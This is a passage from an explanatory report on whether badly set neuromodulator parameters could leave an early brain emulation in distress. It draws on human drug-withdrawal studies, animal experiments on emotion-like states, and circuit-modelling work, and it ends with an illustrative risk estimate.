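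Sources disagree about which symptoms the drugs fail to relieve. The CDC recommends them for signs such as sweating and a racing heart, and lists separate medicines for muscle aches, poor sleep, nausea, cramps and diarrhoea. *Managing Opioid Withdrawal in an Outpatient Setting With Lofexidine or Clonidine* claims that they also ease anxiety, muscle pain and craving. But doctors also prescribe benzodiazepines for anxiety and restlessness in withdrawal, and sedating drugs for insomnia. *Barriers and facilitators to detoxification from opioid substitution treatment* says that even these additions give limited relief. The most likely explanation, given in *Low dose lofexidine for medically directed outpatient opioid tapering in adults*, is that the noradrenaline surge accounts for only part of the syndrome. Opioids also act on many other cells, which adapt too.

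### Antidepressants: how many people, and how badly

Researchers have studied far more people stopping antidepressants than stopping opioids, so estimates of how often withdrawal occurs are better for antidepressants, though they have long been disputed. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (2024), a meta-analysis by Jonathan Henssler and colleagues, covers 79 studies and 21,002 patients. At least one symptom appeared in 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant and in 17% of people who stopped a placebo. In randomised trials that compared the two directly, the difference was only 8 percentage points. Severe symptoms affected 2.8% of people after an antidepressant and 0.6% after a placebo.

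In a second meta-analysis, published in 2025 by Kalfas and colleagues, people who had stopped the drug a week earlier had on average one more symptom on a 43-item checklist than people who had stayed on it or stopped a placebo. Dizziness was the most common symptom, and nausea, vertigo and nervousness were also more frequent. In the five studies that measured depression, stopping did not increase it. Kalfas and colleagues concluded that later depression is a relapse of the original illness. On this evidence, the typical reaction is similar to seasickness, with some anxiety.

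Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, argue that most of the trials behind Henssler's estimate did not measure withdrawal properly. For 52 of the 62 patient groups, the figures came from complaints that patients volunteered, open questions, doctors' judgement or an unstated method. Only five studies, with 601 people, used a suitable checklist or set of questions, and their pooled rate was 55%. That estimate is imprecise (the paper gives its interval as 31% to 81% in one place and 36% to 72% in another), and it includes symptoms that people would have had anyway. Subtracting the placebo rate from comparable trials leaves between 25% and 39%, depending on which of the five studies are counted.

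Members of Henssler's team replied in *Double counting, double standards* (Baethge, Bschor and Henssler, 2025) that the result was still 31% after they corrected the errors that the critics found. They also pointed out that checklists can exaggerate, since in one trial 44% of patients ticked at least one symptom after stopping a placebo. This is a fair point, because headaches and bad nights are common and people who expect withdrawal will notice them more. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* gives rates of 55% in surveys and studies where patients knew what they were taking, and 30% in double-blind studies.

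Neither side has good data on severity. The usual checklist records whether a symptom is present but not how bad it is, so mild dizziness and dizziness that makes someone fall each count as one symptom. Horowitz, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, argue that subtracting the placebo rate therefore hides the cases that matter most. Even in Henssler's figures, severe reactions were about five times as common after the drug as after the placebo.

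The dispute over duration matters more for the theory, because a brain that has adapted for longer might have more to reverse. Baethge and colleagues note that three meta-analyses found no significant link between length of treatment and withdrawal. Horowitz and colleagues answer that most of the trials lasted less than six months, and compare this to looking for a link between age and dementia in people in their twenties. They cite a survey of British therapy patients in which those who had taken antidepressants for over two years had ten times the odds of withdrawal of those who had taken them for under six months. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and long-term users may differ in other ways. The simple model doesn't predict such a large difference, because its sensitivity has almost finished adapting after two or three months. If the survey is even roughly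 right, some of the adaptation must be much slower.

Comparing drugs supports the mismatch account better. Horowitz and colleagues describe a 1998 trial by Rosenbaum and colleagues, in which people stopped an SSRI after taking it for an average of 11 months. Within a week, 66% of those on paroxetine and 60% of those on sertraline had withdrawal symptoms, but only 14% of those on fluoxetine did. Fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks, so its level falls slowly and the brain's sensitivity can readjust as it falls. Although one week was too short to catch any late reactions to fluoxetine, the difference between the drugs is large.

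The timing of distress during a gradual reduction also fits withdrawal. *Absetzen von Antidepressiva kann Entzugssymptome auslösen* (News.at, 2026) reports on a Swiss-led study, headed by Michael Hengartner, that followed 32 adults for 26 weeks as they came off an antidepressant. Nervousness, irritability and mood swings increased when the dose was falling and eased when it was steady. Relapses usually develop more slowly and wouldn't come and go with the dose. Dolan (2026), in *Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal*, adds that accompanying physical symptoms, such as dizziness, help doctors to recognise withdrawal. The participants presumably knew when their dose had fallen, so expectation may account for part of the pattern. Still, the study is a reason to doubt the five depression studies' suggestion that stopping an antidepressant doesn't affect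 mood.

The Canadian guideline group CANMAT describes antidepressant withdrawal as usually mild to moderate and over within a few weeks, though some reported cases last for months. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found only seven studies of symptoms lasting at least six weeks. In one small cohort, the rate of such symptoms was 15%.

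These long cases are hard to explain with the simple model, in which restarting the drug should always work. Cohrs (2026), in *Defending the Mechanistic Plausibility of Protracted and Delayed Antidepressant Withdrawal*, cites an analysis of online forum posts in which 10 of the 19 people who restarted their drug for persistent symptoms did not recover. Cohrs, a psychiatrist who has had protracted withdrawal, suggests that the serotonin system can settle into a different stable state and stay there by itself. This is a hypothesis, and forum users are not a typical sample. But if it is true of some people, correcting the serotonin level in an emulation might not end the distress that the wrong level started.

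### Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease

Antidepressant withdrawal is mostly mild, but withdrawal from drugs that imitate dopamine can be much worse. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine neurons die, so patients take levodopa (L-DOPA) or dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Agonists sometimes cause compulsive gambling or similar problems, and doctors then withdraw them. In 2010, Rabinak and Nirenberg described a withdrawal syndrome in some of these patients. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* lists symptoms including depression, anxiety, agoraphobia, irritability, agitation, fatigue, pain, sweating and craving for the drug. A German neurological guideline, *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, adds panic attacks and compares the syndrome to stimulant withdrawal.

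*Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* reports that higher doses and longer treatment both appear to raise the risk, as would be expected if the brain has adapted to the drug. The review also describes a study of 51 patients in which those with moderate or severe withdrawal needed counselling and had to go back on the agonist. *Diagnosis and treatment of Parkinson´s disease*, another publication of the same German guideline, also suggests considering a return to the agonist in severe and lasting cases, but it recommends no specific treatment because evidence is lacking.

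*Rasagiline Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* notes that neither levodopa nor psychiatric drugs relieve the syndrome. Levodopa's failure is surprising because it supplies dopamine, the chemical that the agonist was imitating. One possible reason is that common agonists such as pramipexole favour the D3 receptor, so dopamine made from levodopa replaces only some of their effect. Whatever the reason, a patient can have enough dopamine to move and still be panicking. Someone who found an emulation sluggish and distressed might raise its dopamine, see it move normally again, and wrongly conclude that it was no longer distressed.

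These patients are an imperfect model for a healthy brain because they have lost many of their dopamine neurons, and most of the patients in the first reports already had trouble controlling their impulses.

### Antipsychotics

Antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, so stopping them should cause dopamine signalling to overshoot. Psychiatrists have found this hard to study because withdrawal looks like the illness returning. *Drawbacks of Olanzapine Therapy* still describes the two as difficult to distinguish. The best evidence therefore comes from people who took the drugs for something other than psychosis.

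In the late 1950s, Leo Hollister and colleagues gave chlorpromazine to patients with tuberculosis because it slowed the growth of the bacteria in the laboratory. Tranter and Healy (1998), in *Neuroleptic discontinuation syndromes*, report that when this double-blind, placebo-controlled trial ended after six months, five of 17 patients developed nausea, vomiting, restlessness and sleeplessness, which restarting the drug could relieve. These symptoms can't be explained by returning psychosis, because the patients were being treated for tuberculosis. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%.

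In a larger trial by Battegay in the 1960s, 55 of 81 psychiatric patients had symptoms after withdrawal. In 46 of them the reaction was so severe that staff restarted the drug within a week, and the symptoms disappeared immediately. Tranter and Healy regard such early onset and quick relief as the best signs of withdrawal, because relapses rarely cluster in the first week and often respond slowly to treatment.

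Some reactions last much longer. Two patients who stopped metoclopramide, a dopamine blocker taken for nausea, had akathisia and depression that took 18 and 27 months to resolve. Tranter and Healy also treated a woman who had spent 29 years on a pill combining an antidepressant with a small dose of an antipsychotic. After they withdrew the antipsychotic, she had sudden fits of weeping with no sad thoughts to explain them, "as though someone pressed a button". Her sleep and appetite were normal, unlike in her earlier depressions. The weeping stopped after about six months, with help from mianserin.

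It is less clear that dopamine is responsible for all this. Chlorpromazine also blocks receptors for acetylcholine, histamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, and stopping any drug that blocks acetylcholine can by itself cause nausea, insomnia and restlessness. The long cases are single reports without comparison groups. Even so, akathisia can follow either starting or stopping a dopamine blocker. The distress seems to depend more on whether the dopamine signal has moved away from what the brain is used to than on whether it is high or low.

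### A scanned brain that had adapted to something

Nobody has observed withdrawal in an emulation, so the risk is inferred from these patients. Suppose a donor has taken an SSRI for years. Their serotonin level is about double the normal level, and the cells that receive it are half as sensitive. A scan that counts receptors records the reduced sensitivity accurately. But it can't show how fast the serotonin neurons were firing, and the drug may no longer be in the tissue, so the builders use a normal serotonin level from a textbook. The emulation then starts with normal serotonin and half the normal sensitivity, like a person on the first day off the drug.

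A reviewer would see a normal serotonin level and a receptor count that matches the donor's. They could detect the fault only if they knew the donor's serotonin level.

Such donors would not be rare. Moncrieff and colleagues report that almost a fifth of people in the UK and the US take an antidepressant in any year, and that half of British users have done so for more than a year, which is nearly one person in ten in the UK. Opioids may be a greater danger. Detailed scanning requires preserved tissue, so the first human donors would probably be people near death, many of whom take morphine for pain. If the scan captured the adapted enzymes in the locus coeruleus but the model did not include morphine, the emulation would wake in opioid withdrawal. Long stress or untreated illness could leave similar adaptations, and the builders would have no prescription record to alert them.

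Some withdrawal symptoms would not carry over to an emulation. Many of the symptoms patients report are physical, and an emulation without a body can't vomit or sweat. Most healthy people also tolerate a few hours of low serotonin, but many recovered patients on SSRIs do not, and they are the donors most likely to have adapted receptors.

The mismatch arises only if the scan shows the adaptation but not what the brain had adapted to. A project that took both receptor numbers and neuromodulator levels from textbooks would avoid it, but the emulation would match the donor less closely. A scan that missed the part of the cell that had changed would also avoid it. In SSRI users, a receptor count might not reveal much. Horowitz and colleagues say that long use reduces receptor numbers, but they also mention other widespread changes, which might be in enzymes or connections that the scan doesn't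 measure.

A better project could infer the serotonin level from the same brain. Recordings made while the donor was alive would help, particularly if the builders fitted the serotonin level and the receptor response together. A list of the donor's medicines would also help, because the builders could then model the drug's effects, for instance by slowing serotonin reuptake as the SSRI did.

Working adaptation rules would also make a lasting mismatch unlikely, since the emulation's receptors would recover as a patient's do. The emulation would still have to go through that recovery, which takes several weeks of simulated time in the simple model. The rules also need the right target. If the builders set it from the donor's sensitivity on the day of the scan, the rules would maintain the drug-adapted sensitivity and keep the emulation in withdrawal.

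## Animal experiments in the species likely to be emulated first

The first emulations will probably be of worms, flies, fish and mice, whose small brains are easier to map than human brains. These animals can't say how a drug makes them feel, but researchers can change their brains in ways that no human volunteer would accept, such as removing one type of receptor from one group of cells. Some of these changes produce lasting states that look like fear, pessimism or loss of interest. But a change that calms one species can make another more fearful, so builders can't rely on human drug evidence to determine which settings to avoid in a fly or a fish.

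### How bees respond to ambiguous cues

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. Researchers look for the same tendency in animals with the ambiguous-cue test, also called a judgement bias test. *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) used it on honeybees in four steps.

1. They gave each bee 12 trials with two smells, which were different mixtures of the same two chemicals. One smell came with sugar water, and the other came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, with weaker sugar water.
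2. The bees learned to extend their proboscis for the good smell and withhold it for the bad one, though some still made mistakes.
3. The team shook half of the bees for a minute to imitate a predator breaking into the hive.
4. Within five minutes, the team began presenting both smells and three mixtures in between, without any reward, and recorded whether each bee extended its proboscis.

The 78 shaken bees responded to the good smell as often as the 69 undisturbed ones, but less often to the bad smell and the mixture most like it. A separate group of shaken bees had about 49% less dopamine and 67% less serotonin in their haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood. They also had 28% less octopamine, the insect counterpart of noradrenaline. This doesn't show that the lower levels caused the shaken bees' pessimism, because nobody changed the levels directly, and haemolymph may not reflect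 what happens in the brain.

The shaken bees may not have been pessimistic. They differed most from unshaken bees in their response to the bad smell itself, which wasn't ambiguous. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, note that shaking may have aroused the bees and so made them better at telling smells apart.

Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, designed a test to rule this out. They trained 48 bumblebees to read a coloured screen. One colour meant strong sugar water in the chamber on one side, and another meant weaker sugar water in the chamber on the other. The team then shook 16 bees, briefly trapped 16 under a sponge and left 16 alone. Afterwards they showed every bee colours in between the two it had learned. A bee has to choose a chamber in this test, so it can't seem pessimistic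 just by failing to respond.

The chance that a bee chose the strong-sugar chamber followed the curve

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ))

Here C is the colour's position, from 1 (strong sugar) to 5 (weak sugar), B is the position at which a bee chooses the two chambers equally often, and σ is the noise in its judgement. σ was 0.56 in all three groups, but B was 3.38 in undisturbed bees, 2.68 in trapped bees and 2.55 in shaken bees. For the middle colour, these values give a 66% chance of choosing the strong-sugar chamber for undisturbed bees, 36% for trapped bees and 31% for shaken bees.

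All the bees chose correctly when they saw the two trained colours, so the stressed bees were no better at telling colours apart. Procenko and colleagues calculate that the shaken bees behaved as though strong sugar were available on only 6% to 18% of trials, when it had been available on 50% in training, and they find the size of this shift surprising. The experimenter knew which treatment each bee had received, but the team had registered its hypothesis and analysis in advance. This is the best evidence that an insect can become pessimistic, but it is not evidence about neuromodulators, which the team did not measure.

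Baciadonna and colleagues know of such tests in only three invertebrates: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies. Shaken flies were less likely to approach an ambiguous smell, but the experimenters tested them in groups, so the flies may have influenced each other. Nobody seems to have tried the test on the roundworm.

### Unexpected sugar and dopamine

The best evidence that dopamine affects these judgements comes from bees in the opposite state. In 2016, Perry and colleagues gave bumblebees an unexpected drop of strong sugar water. The bees were then quicker to approach ambiguous colours and to resume foraging after a simulated attack. Fluphenazine, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine, eliminated both effects.

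Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa argue in *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) that the sugar may simply have made the bees keener to forage. It had warmed the bees' bodies, which is a sign of foraging motivation. They also find the role of dopamine puzzling, because earlier work on bees had linked sugar rewards to octopamine. Perry's team had also tried to block octopamine and saw no effect, but the drug they used, mianserin, mainly blocks serotonin receptors.

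Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, found a different problem. An animal that has learned to visit one colour and avoid another often likes a third colour at least as much as the rewarded one if the third is further from the avoided colour. This is called peak shift. Bees that received unexpected sugar visited the ambiguous colour more, as in Perry's experiment, but they also showed less peak shift. When Strang and Muth trained other bees in ways that eliminated peak shift, the sugar no longer made a difference. Sugar may therefore have changed how the bees generalised from what they had learned, without making them more hopeful.

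*Shared feelings?* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which 48 rewarded and 48 unrewarded bees chose between two arms of a maze. The rewarded bees again made more optimistic choices, which a general increase in activity can't explain. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* adds that explaining the results by motivation only replaces one mental state with another.

Even if the optimism was real, blocking dopamine removed a good effect rather than causing a bad one. An emulated bee with weak dopamine signalling might therefore fail to cheer up without being more pessimistic than usual.

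### Serotonin and anxiety-like behaviour

Researchers have changed serotonin in animals more directly. Fossat and colleagues (2014) put crayfish in a cross-shaped water maze with two bright arms and two dark ones. According to *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, undisturbed crayfish explored the whole maze with a slight preference for the dark, but crayfish that had received electric shocks mostly avoided the light. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug used to treat anxiety in humans, restored their normal behaviour. The team compared the behaviour of the shocked crayfish to anxiety rather than fear because the threat had already passed.

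*Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that stressed crayfish had more serotonin in their brains, that injecting serotonin made unstressed crayfish avoid the light, and that blocking serotonin receptors reduced the avoidance. Dopamine seemed to play no part. Too much serotonin is therefore enough to cause an anxiety-like state in crayfish.

Raising serotonin has the opposite effect in some other animals, even other crustaceans. *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness* reports that the SSRI fluoxetine made shore crabs less inclined to hide. Untreated crabs spent about 200 seconds in the dark zone, and crabs on the higher dose spent 132. *Anxiolytic-like effects of acute serotonin-releasing agents in zebrafish models of anxiety* found that drugs that release serotonin also made zebrafish bolder. Flies are more like crayfish. Baciadonna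 and colleagues describe an experiment in which flies with less of the serotonin transporter, and so presumably slower reuptake, kept closer to the walls.

| Animal | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crayfish | Serotonin injection | More avoidance of light |
| Fly | Less serotonin transporter | More time near the walls |
| Shore crab | Reuptake blocker in the water | Less time in the dark |
| Zebrafish | Serotonin-releasing drugs | More time in the white half of the tank |

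Differences in dose or method may explain some of the disagreement, since injecting serotonin is not the same as blocking its reuptake. But a builder who relied on the crayfish result would predict the wrong direction of effect for a zebrafish.

### Flies that stop trying

In *Serotonin modulates a depression-like state in Drosophila responsive to lithium treatment*, Ries, Hermanns and colleagues (2017) vibrated male flies for about 10 hours a day, then measured how often each fly tried to cross a gap slightly too wide for it. Over three days, the rate of attempts fell from 50% to 30%. The stressed flies also walked less and took longer to start courting, and hungry ones were less likely to stop for something sweet. They still ran away normally when startled, so they weren't just tired or injured.

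A low dose of lithium restored normal climbing in stressed flies, but a high dose made both stressed and unstressed flies climb excessively. Fluoxetine helped somewhat less than the low dose of lithium. Sugar also worked, including a sweet sugar with no nutritional value for flies.

Serotonin's effect depended on where it acted. Ries and colleagues found about 21% less serotonin in one part of the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures involved in learning and motivation, but no clear change elsewhere. Serotonin encourages climbing in that part, where it acts on 1A receptors, and discourages it in another part, where it acts on 1B receptors. Flies with fewer 1B receptors never developed the depression-like state, but those with fewer 1A receptors did, and sugar no longer helped them.

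If both receptors responded too strongly in an emulated fly, the effects might cancel out, but the same error at 1B receptors alone could leave it listless. Silencing the neurons that supply serotonin to the mushroom bodies didn't make unstressed flies stop climbing, but it prevented sugar from helping stressed ones. This resembles the tryptophan experiments, in which low serotonin barely affected healthy people. An emulated fly with too little serotonin might seem normal when tested without stress but fail to recover from stress.

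Activating all of a fly's serotonin neurons can have the opposite effect of activating a few. *Big Lessons from Tiny Flies* describes a small group of these neurons that makes even well-fed flies eat, whereas activating all of them at once suppresses feeding.

### Zebrafish that struggle and then give up

The clearest account of how a neuromodulator changes behavioral state comes from zebrafish larvae. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, held larvae in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. Normally the stripes responded to a fish's swimming as if the fish were moving forward. When the team switched this feedback off, the fish swam harder, then stopped for tens of seconds.

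Noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain drive both phases. Noradrenaline quickly excites the circuits for swimming. It also causes glia, cells that surround and regulate neurons, to release the chemical ATP. Enzymes outside the cells convert ATP to adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. This second route is slower, so the struggle comes first. Different drugs block the two phases.

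| Drug | Receptors blocked | Struggling | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol | Beta receptors for noradrenaline | Much weaker | No clear change on average |
| Prazosin | Alpha-1 receptors for noradrenaline | No clear change | Much less |
| Caffeine | Adenosine receptors | No clear change | Less |

These results build on a 2019 study by Yu Mu and colleagues, who first showed that the glia make the fish stop. According to Janelia's *Frustrated Fish Give Up Thanks to Glia, Not Just Neurons*, fish with overactive glia spent more than half their time passive, while normal fish rarely paused. A fish emulation that included only neurons would lack the cells that end the struggle, so too much noradrenaline might keep it struggling.

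The neurons involved in the fish's passivity also help them cope with low oxygen. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that activating these neurons for a minute changed swimming and breathing in much the same way as low oxygen did. The passive fish may therefore stop to save oxygen rather than because they are hopeless. Some noradrenaline faults in fish look more like inattention than distress. *adgrl3.1-deficient zebrafish show noradrenaline-mediated externalizing behaviors* describes mutant fish that responded too early in an attention task, and the noradrenaline reuptake blocker atomoxetine fully corrected this.

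### Switching neurons on and off in mice

Of the species likely to be emulated early, mice are the closest to people, and researchers can use light to control specific neurons in them. In *Dopamine neurons modulate neural encoding and expression of depression-related behaviour*, Tye and colleagues (2013) silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain. The mice struggled less when hung by the tail and showed less preference for sugar water. In mice that had gone through weeks of mild stress, making the same neurons fire in bursts restored both behaviours.

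Chaudhury and colleagues (2013) found almost the reverse in *Rapid regulation of depression-related behaviours by control of midbrain dopamine neurons*. Their mice had faced a different kind of stress, attacks by an aggressive mouse. Bursts of dopamine firing then made the mice avoid company and lose interest in sugar, while steady low-frequency firing did not. Silencing the dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens protected mice from the effects of the attacks, but silencing those that project to the prefrontal cortex made them more vulnerable. A single setting for dopamine firing across the whole brain couldn't reproduce both effects.

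For noradrenaline, the danger seems to lie in the steady level. In *CRH Engagement of the Locus Coeruleus Noradrenergic System Mediates Stress-Induced Anxiety*, McCall and colleagues (2015) raised the tonic firing of the locus coeruleus in unstressed mice. The mice became more anxious in standard tests and avoided the place where they were stimulated, whereas bursts of firing did not have these effects. Silencing the locus coeruleus during stress prevented the usual anxiety-like behaviour afterwards. Raising tonic firing in this way is close to setting only the noradrenaline level wrong.

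### The same chemical with different jobs

The receptors for octopamine and noradrenaline are related, according to *General Stress Responses in the Honey Bee*, and both chemicals increase arousal. In mammals, the reward signal for learning is carried mainly by dopamine, but in bees and crickets octopamine also carries that signal, and dopamine carries the punishment signal. In flies, dopamine carries both, with different dopamine neurons reaching different compartments of the mushroom bodies. Increasing dopamine throughout an emulated fly's brain would therefore strengthen the reward and punishment signals together.

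The effects of raising dopamine also vary among stressed insects. Baciadonna and colleagues report that L-DOPA reduced honeybees' aversion to predators and restored their ability to learn smells. *Modelling Neural Disorders* reports that in flies that had learned poorly after repeated shaking, L-DOPA made the problem worse and lowering dopamine helped. Extra dopamine receptors of one type in the mushroom bodies, a gain error, impaired learning even in unstressed flies. The kind of stress may explain part of the contrast, because *Role of dopamine signaling in male courtship suppression induced by confinement stress* notes that stress can raise or lower dopamine, depending on its type, length and intensity.

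The same drug can also act differently in different species. Ries and colleagues gave healthy flies 8-OH-DPAT, which activates 1B receptors in flies, and the flies climbed less. In vertebrates, the drug mainly activates 1A receptors, and activating those receptors in flies has the opposite effect on climbing.

### Emotion-like behaviour and feeling

Baciadonna and colleagues list features that distinguish emotion-like states from reflexes. An emotion-like state outlasts its cause, grows with the strength of the cause, is positive or negative, and affects behaviour in other situations. The stressed flies fit this description fairly well, since they lost interest in several activities unrelated to vibration. Baciadonna, who worked on Perry's experiment, co-wrote this 2026 review with two of Perry's critics, Baracchi and Giurfa. They now agree that insects have core components of emotion but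 leave open whether insects feel anything.

A response to psychiatric drugs doesn't settle whether insects have feelings. Lithium, for example, acts on many processes in cells and could restore a fly's climbing without relieving any unhappiness. Bateson and colleagues don't claim that bees have feelings, but they argue that it is inconsistent to treat pessimistic choices as evidence of anxiety in dogs and not in bees. That is fair, though one could also be consistent by trusting the test less in dogs.

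An emulated fly can therefore be distressed only if flies can feel and emulations can too, and both are uncertain. There is much less doubt that mice can feel, because their brains are built on the same plan as ours and they avoid places where their noradrenaline neurons were overactive.

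## How likely a distressing setting is in an early emulation

Nobody has measured how often a badly set neuromodulator would leave an emulation in distress, but the drug experiments provide some of the numbers needed to estimate it. Under middling assumptions, an emulation whose builders choose its neuromodulator settings by hand has about a 6% chance of ending up with a distressing setting. Changing any one assumption can lower that estimate roughly tenfold or raise it roughly threefold. All these figures assume that the emulation can feel, so a reader who gives that a 50% chance would halve them.

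### How an emulation error differs from a drug

The drug evidence is useful only if a wrong parameter does to an emulation roughly what a drug does to a person. The parameter could do more harm in some ways. Researchers keep volunteers' doses within safe limits, whereas a misplaced decimal point could make a receptor ten times too responsive. A living brain also counteracts a drug, partly by changing its receptor numbers. For example, mice that can't make serotonin in the brain have more 1A and 1B receptors, according to *Impacts of Brain Serotonin Deficiency following Tph2 Inactivation on Development*. An emulation with fixed receptor numbers couldn't adapt this way.

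A drug wears off, but a wrong parameter stays until someone changes it. This mainly affects how long an emulation would suffer, though it also gives some harms time to build up, such as the slow fall in learned values that a dopamine offset causes. A parameter error may affect every region at once, but this adds less to the risk than one might expect, because a D2 blocker already reaches D2 receptors throughout the brain.

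Other differences lower the risk. Most drugs have more than one target, so some of the volunteers' distress may come from effects that a single wrong parameter wouldn't reproduce. A crude emulation may also lack the systems that turn an error into distress, such as the noradrenaline system that may contribute to akathisia.

An emulation may have no body, which would spare it the overheating that makes serotonin toxicity so dangerous but might not protect it from akathisia. *"Phantom akathisia" in an amputated leg of a sarcoma patient* describes a woman who took prochlorperazine, a dopamine blocker, and became restless and agitated, with an unpleasant itch in a leg she no longer had. The symptoms disappeared rapidly when she stopped the drug. This is a single case, and the rest of her body was intact, but it suggests that the brain can produce akathisia in a limb that isn't there. An emulation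 of an adult's brain would presumably still represent the legs that the brain had controlled.

On balance, these differences probably make the risk higher than the drug evidence suggests if the emulation is detailed and its settings are fixed, and lower if the emulation is crude.

### Splitting the probability

A wrong setting causes distress only if the emulation runs in an organised way, the setting is far enough from its correct value, and the resulting state is unpleasant. Call the probabilities of these O, W and U, each conditional on the one before. If an emulation has k independent settings that could go wrong, the chance that at least one of them causes distress is

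P = O × [1 − (1 − W × U)^k]

W depends on how much error a brain can tolerate, which researchers have measured best for D2 receptors. Healthy volunteers became restless when a blocker left about 40% of the normal D2 signal, a 2.5-fold reduction. Movement side effects become more likely in patients when about 22% is left, a 4.5-fold reduction. Suppose that builders' errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, so that a setting is as likely to be twice too high as twice too low, and that about two thirds of settings fall within a factor f of the correct value. The chance that a setting is too weak by more than a factor t is then

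W = Φ(−ln t / ln f)

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point.

| Typical error, f | More than 2.5 times too weak | More than 4.5 times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |

A typical error of two- or threefold seems realistic for settings that builders take from the literature. Published figures for the amount of dopamine in a vesicle differ by up to 30-fold, and if that range covers about 95% of the plausible values, f is 2.3. In a talk at the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018), the neuroscientist Eve Marder reported that many parameters of one small crustacean circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals, so a value measured perfectly in one animal could be well off for another. The example below uses a W of 10%, with a range of 1.5% to 35%. It counts only signals that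 are too weak, because the volunteer experiments provide little evidence about D2 receptors that respond too strongly.

U varies greatly between neuromodulators. About 40% or more of healthy volunteers became dysphoric after strong dopamine blockade, but almost none did after serotonin depletion. If a quarter of an emulation's settings resembled dopamine blockade (with U at 40%) and the rest resembled serotonin depletion (with U at 1%), the average U would be about 11%. The example uses 10%.

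The other two numbers are closer to guesses. Builders will keep adjusting a model until it does something sensible, so O is 60%, with a range of 30% to 90%. An emulation with three neuromodulators, each with its own release, reuptake and receptors, might have ten settings that matter, so k is 10.

With these middle values, W × U is 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten settings causes distress is 9.6%, and P is 5.7%. The table shows how P changes when one number moves to the end of its range and the others stay in the middle.

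| Quantity | Range | P at the low end | P at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, the model runs in an organised way | 30% to 90% | 3% | 9% |
| W, a setting is far enough off | 1.5% to 35% | 0.9% | 18% |
| U, the state is unpleasant | 1% to 40% | 0.6% | 20% |
| k, the number of settings | 3 to 30 | 1.8% | 16% |

U matters most, so the risk depends mainly on which settings the builders get wrong. Ten settings that all acted like serotonin depletion would be less dangerous than one that acted like dopamine blockade. W matters almost as much as U. The calculation is illustrative, and its result is very uncertain. P would be about 0.01% if all four numbers were at the low ends of their ranges and 89% if all were at the high ends.

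The settings may not be independent. If the same mistake threw off all ten, and all ten either caused distress or didn't, P would drop to 0.6%. But errors can also make each other worse, as haloperidol and MDMA did in volunteers. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that effects too subtle to matter individually could interact strongly in an emulation. P applies to each design, not each run, so if a team runs a thousand copies of one design, probably either all of them will be distressed or none will.

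### Many settings that fit the same data

Fitting the model to recordings of a real brain may not shrink W, even though one would expect a badly wrong setting to produce the wrong activity. The best-known evidence for this comes from a circuit of a few neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, which produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model with one cell for each group and seven synapses between them. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from no effect to nearly complete control of the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

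The cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. Prinz and colleagues compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of these circuits, 452,516, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range on every feature. They included every possible combination of cells, and all but one of the synapses appeared at every strength tested. Even among circuits that matched each other to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses covered the whole range of strengths. Someone who fitted this model to a healthy lobster could therefore get a synapse wrong by a factor of ten or more and see no sign of it in the rhythm.

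Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits have such disparate parameters, and whether a database of models can show that they do. Marder's measurements suggest that real animals do differ, but by much less than the models. This objection has limited force for emulations, because even if every lobster had identical synapses, a builder with only a recording of the rhythm couldn't tell which of the 452,516 circuits was the lobster's.

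Circuits that match at rest can behave differently when conditions change. Vargas and Prinz (2007), in *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, applied simulated dopamine to all 452,516 circuits. Only some of them responded as the real circuit does. The others had a normal resting rhythm but the wrong response to dopamine, a kind of fault that fitting to a resting animal would miss. Testing with dopamine rules out some circuits but doesn't identify a single correct one, because those that passed still differed widely in some of their parameters.

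Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, found similar differences in an even simpler circuit, two cells that inhibit each other and fire in turn. They selected 7,690 versions with nearly the same timing between the cells, then reduced one type of ion channel in one cell to nothing, or doubled it, in steps. Many neuromodulators work by changing such channels. Several of the 14 changes made more than half of the circuits fail, while others left most circuits almost unaffected. The cell that fell silent was usually the unaltered one. Two emulations that behave identically when calm might likewise behave very differently when stress raises noradrenaline.

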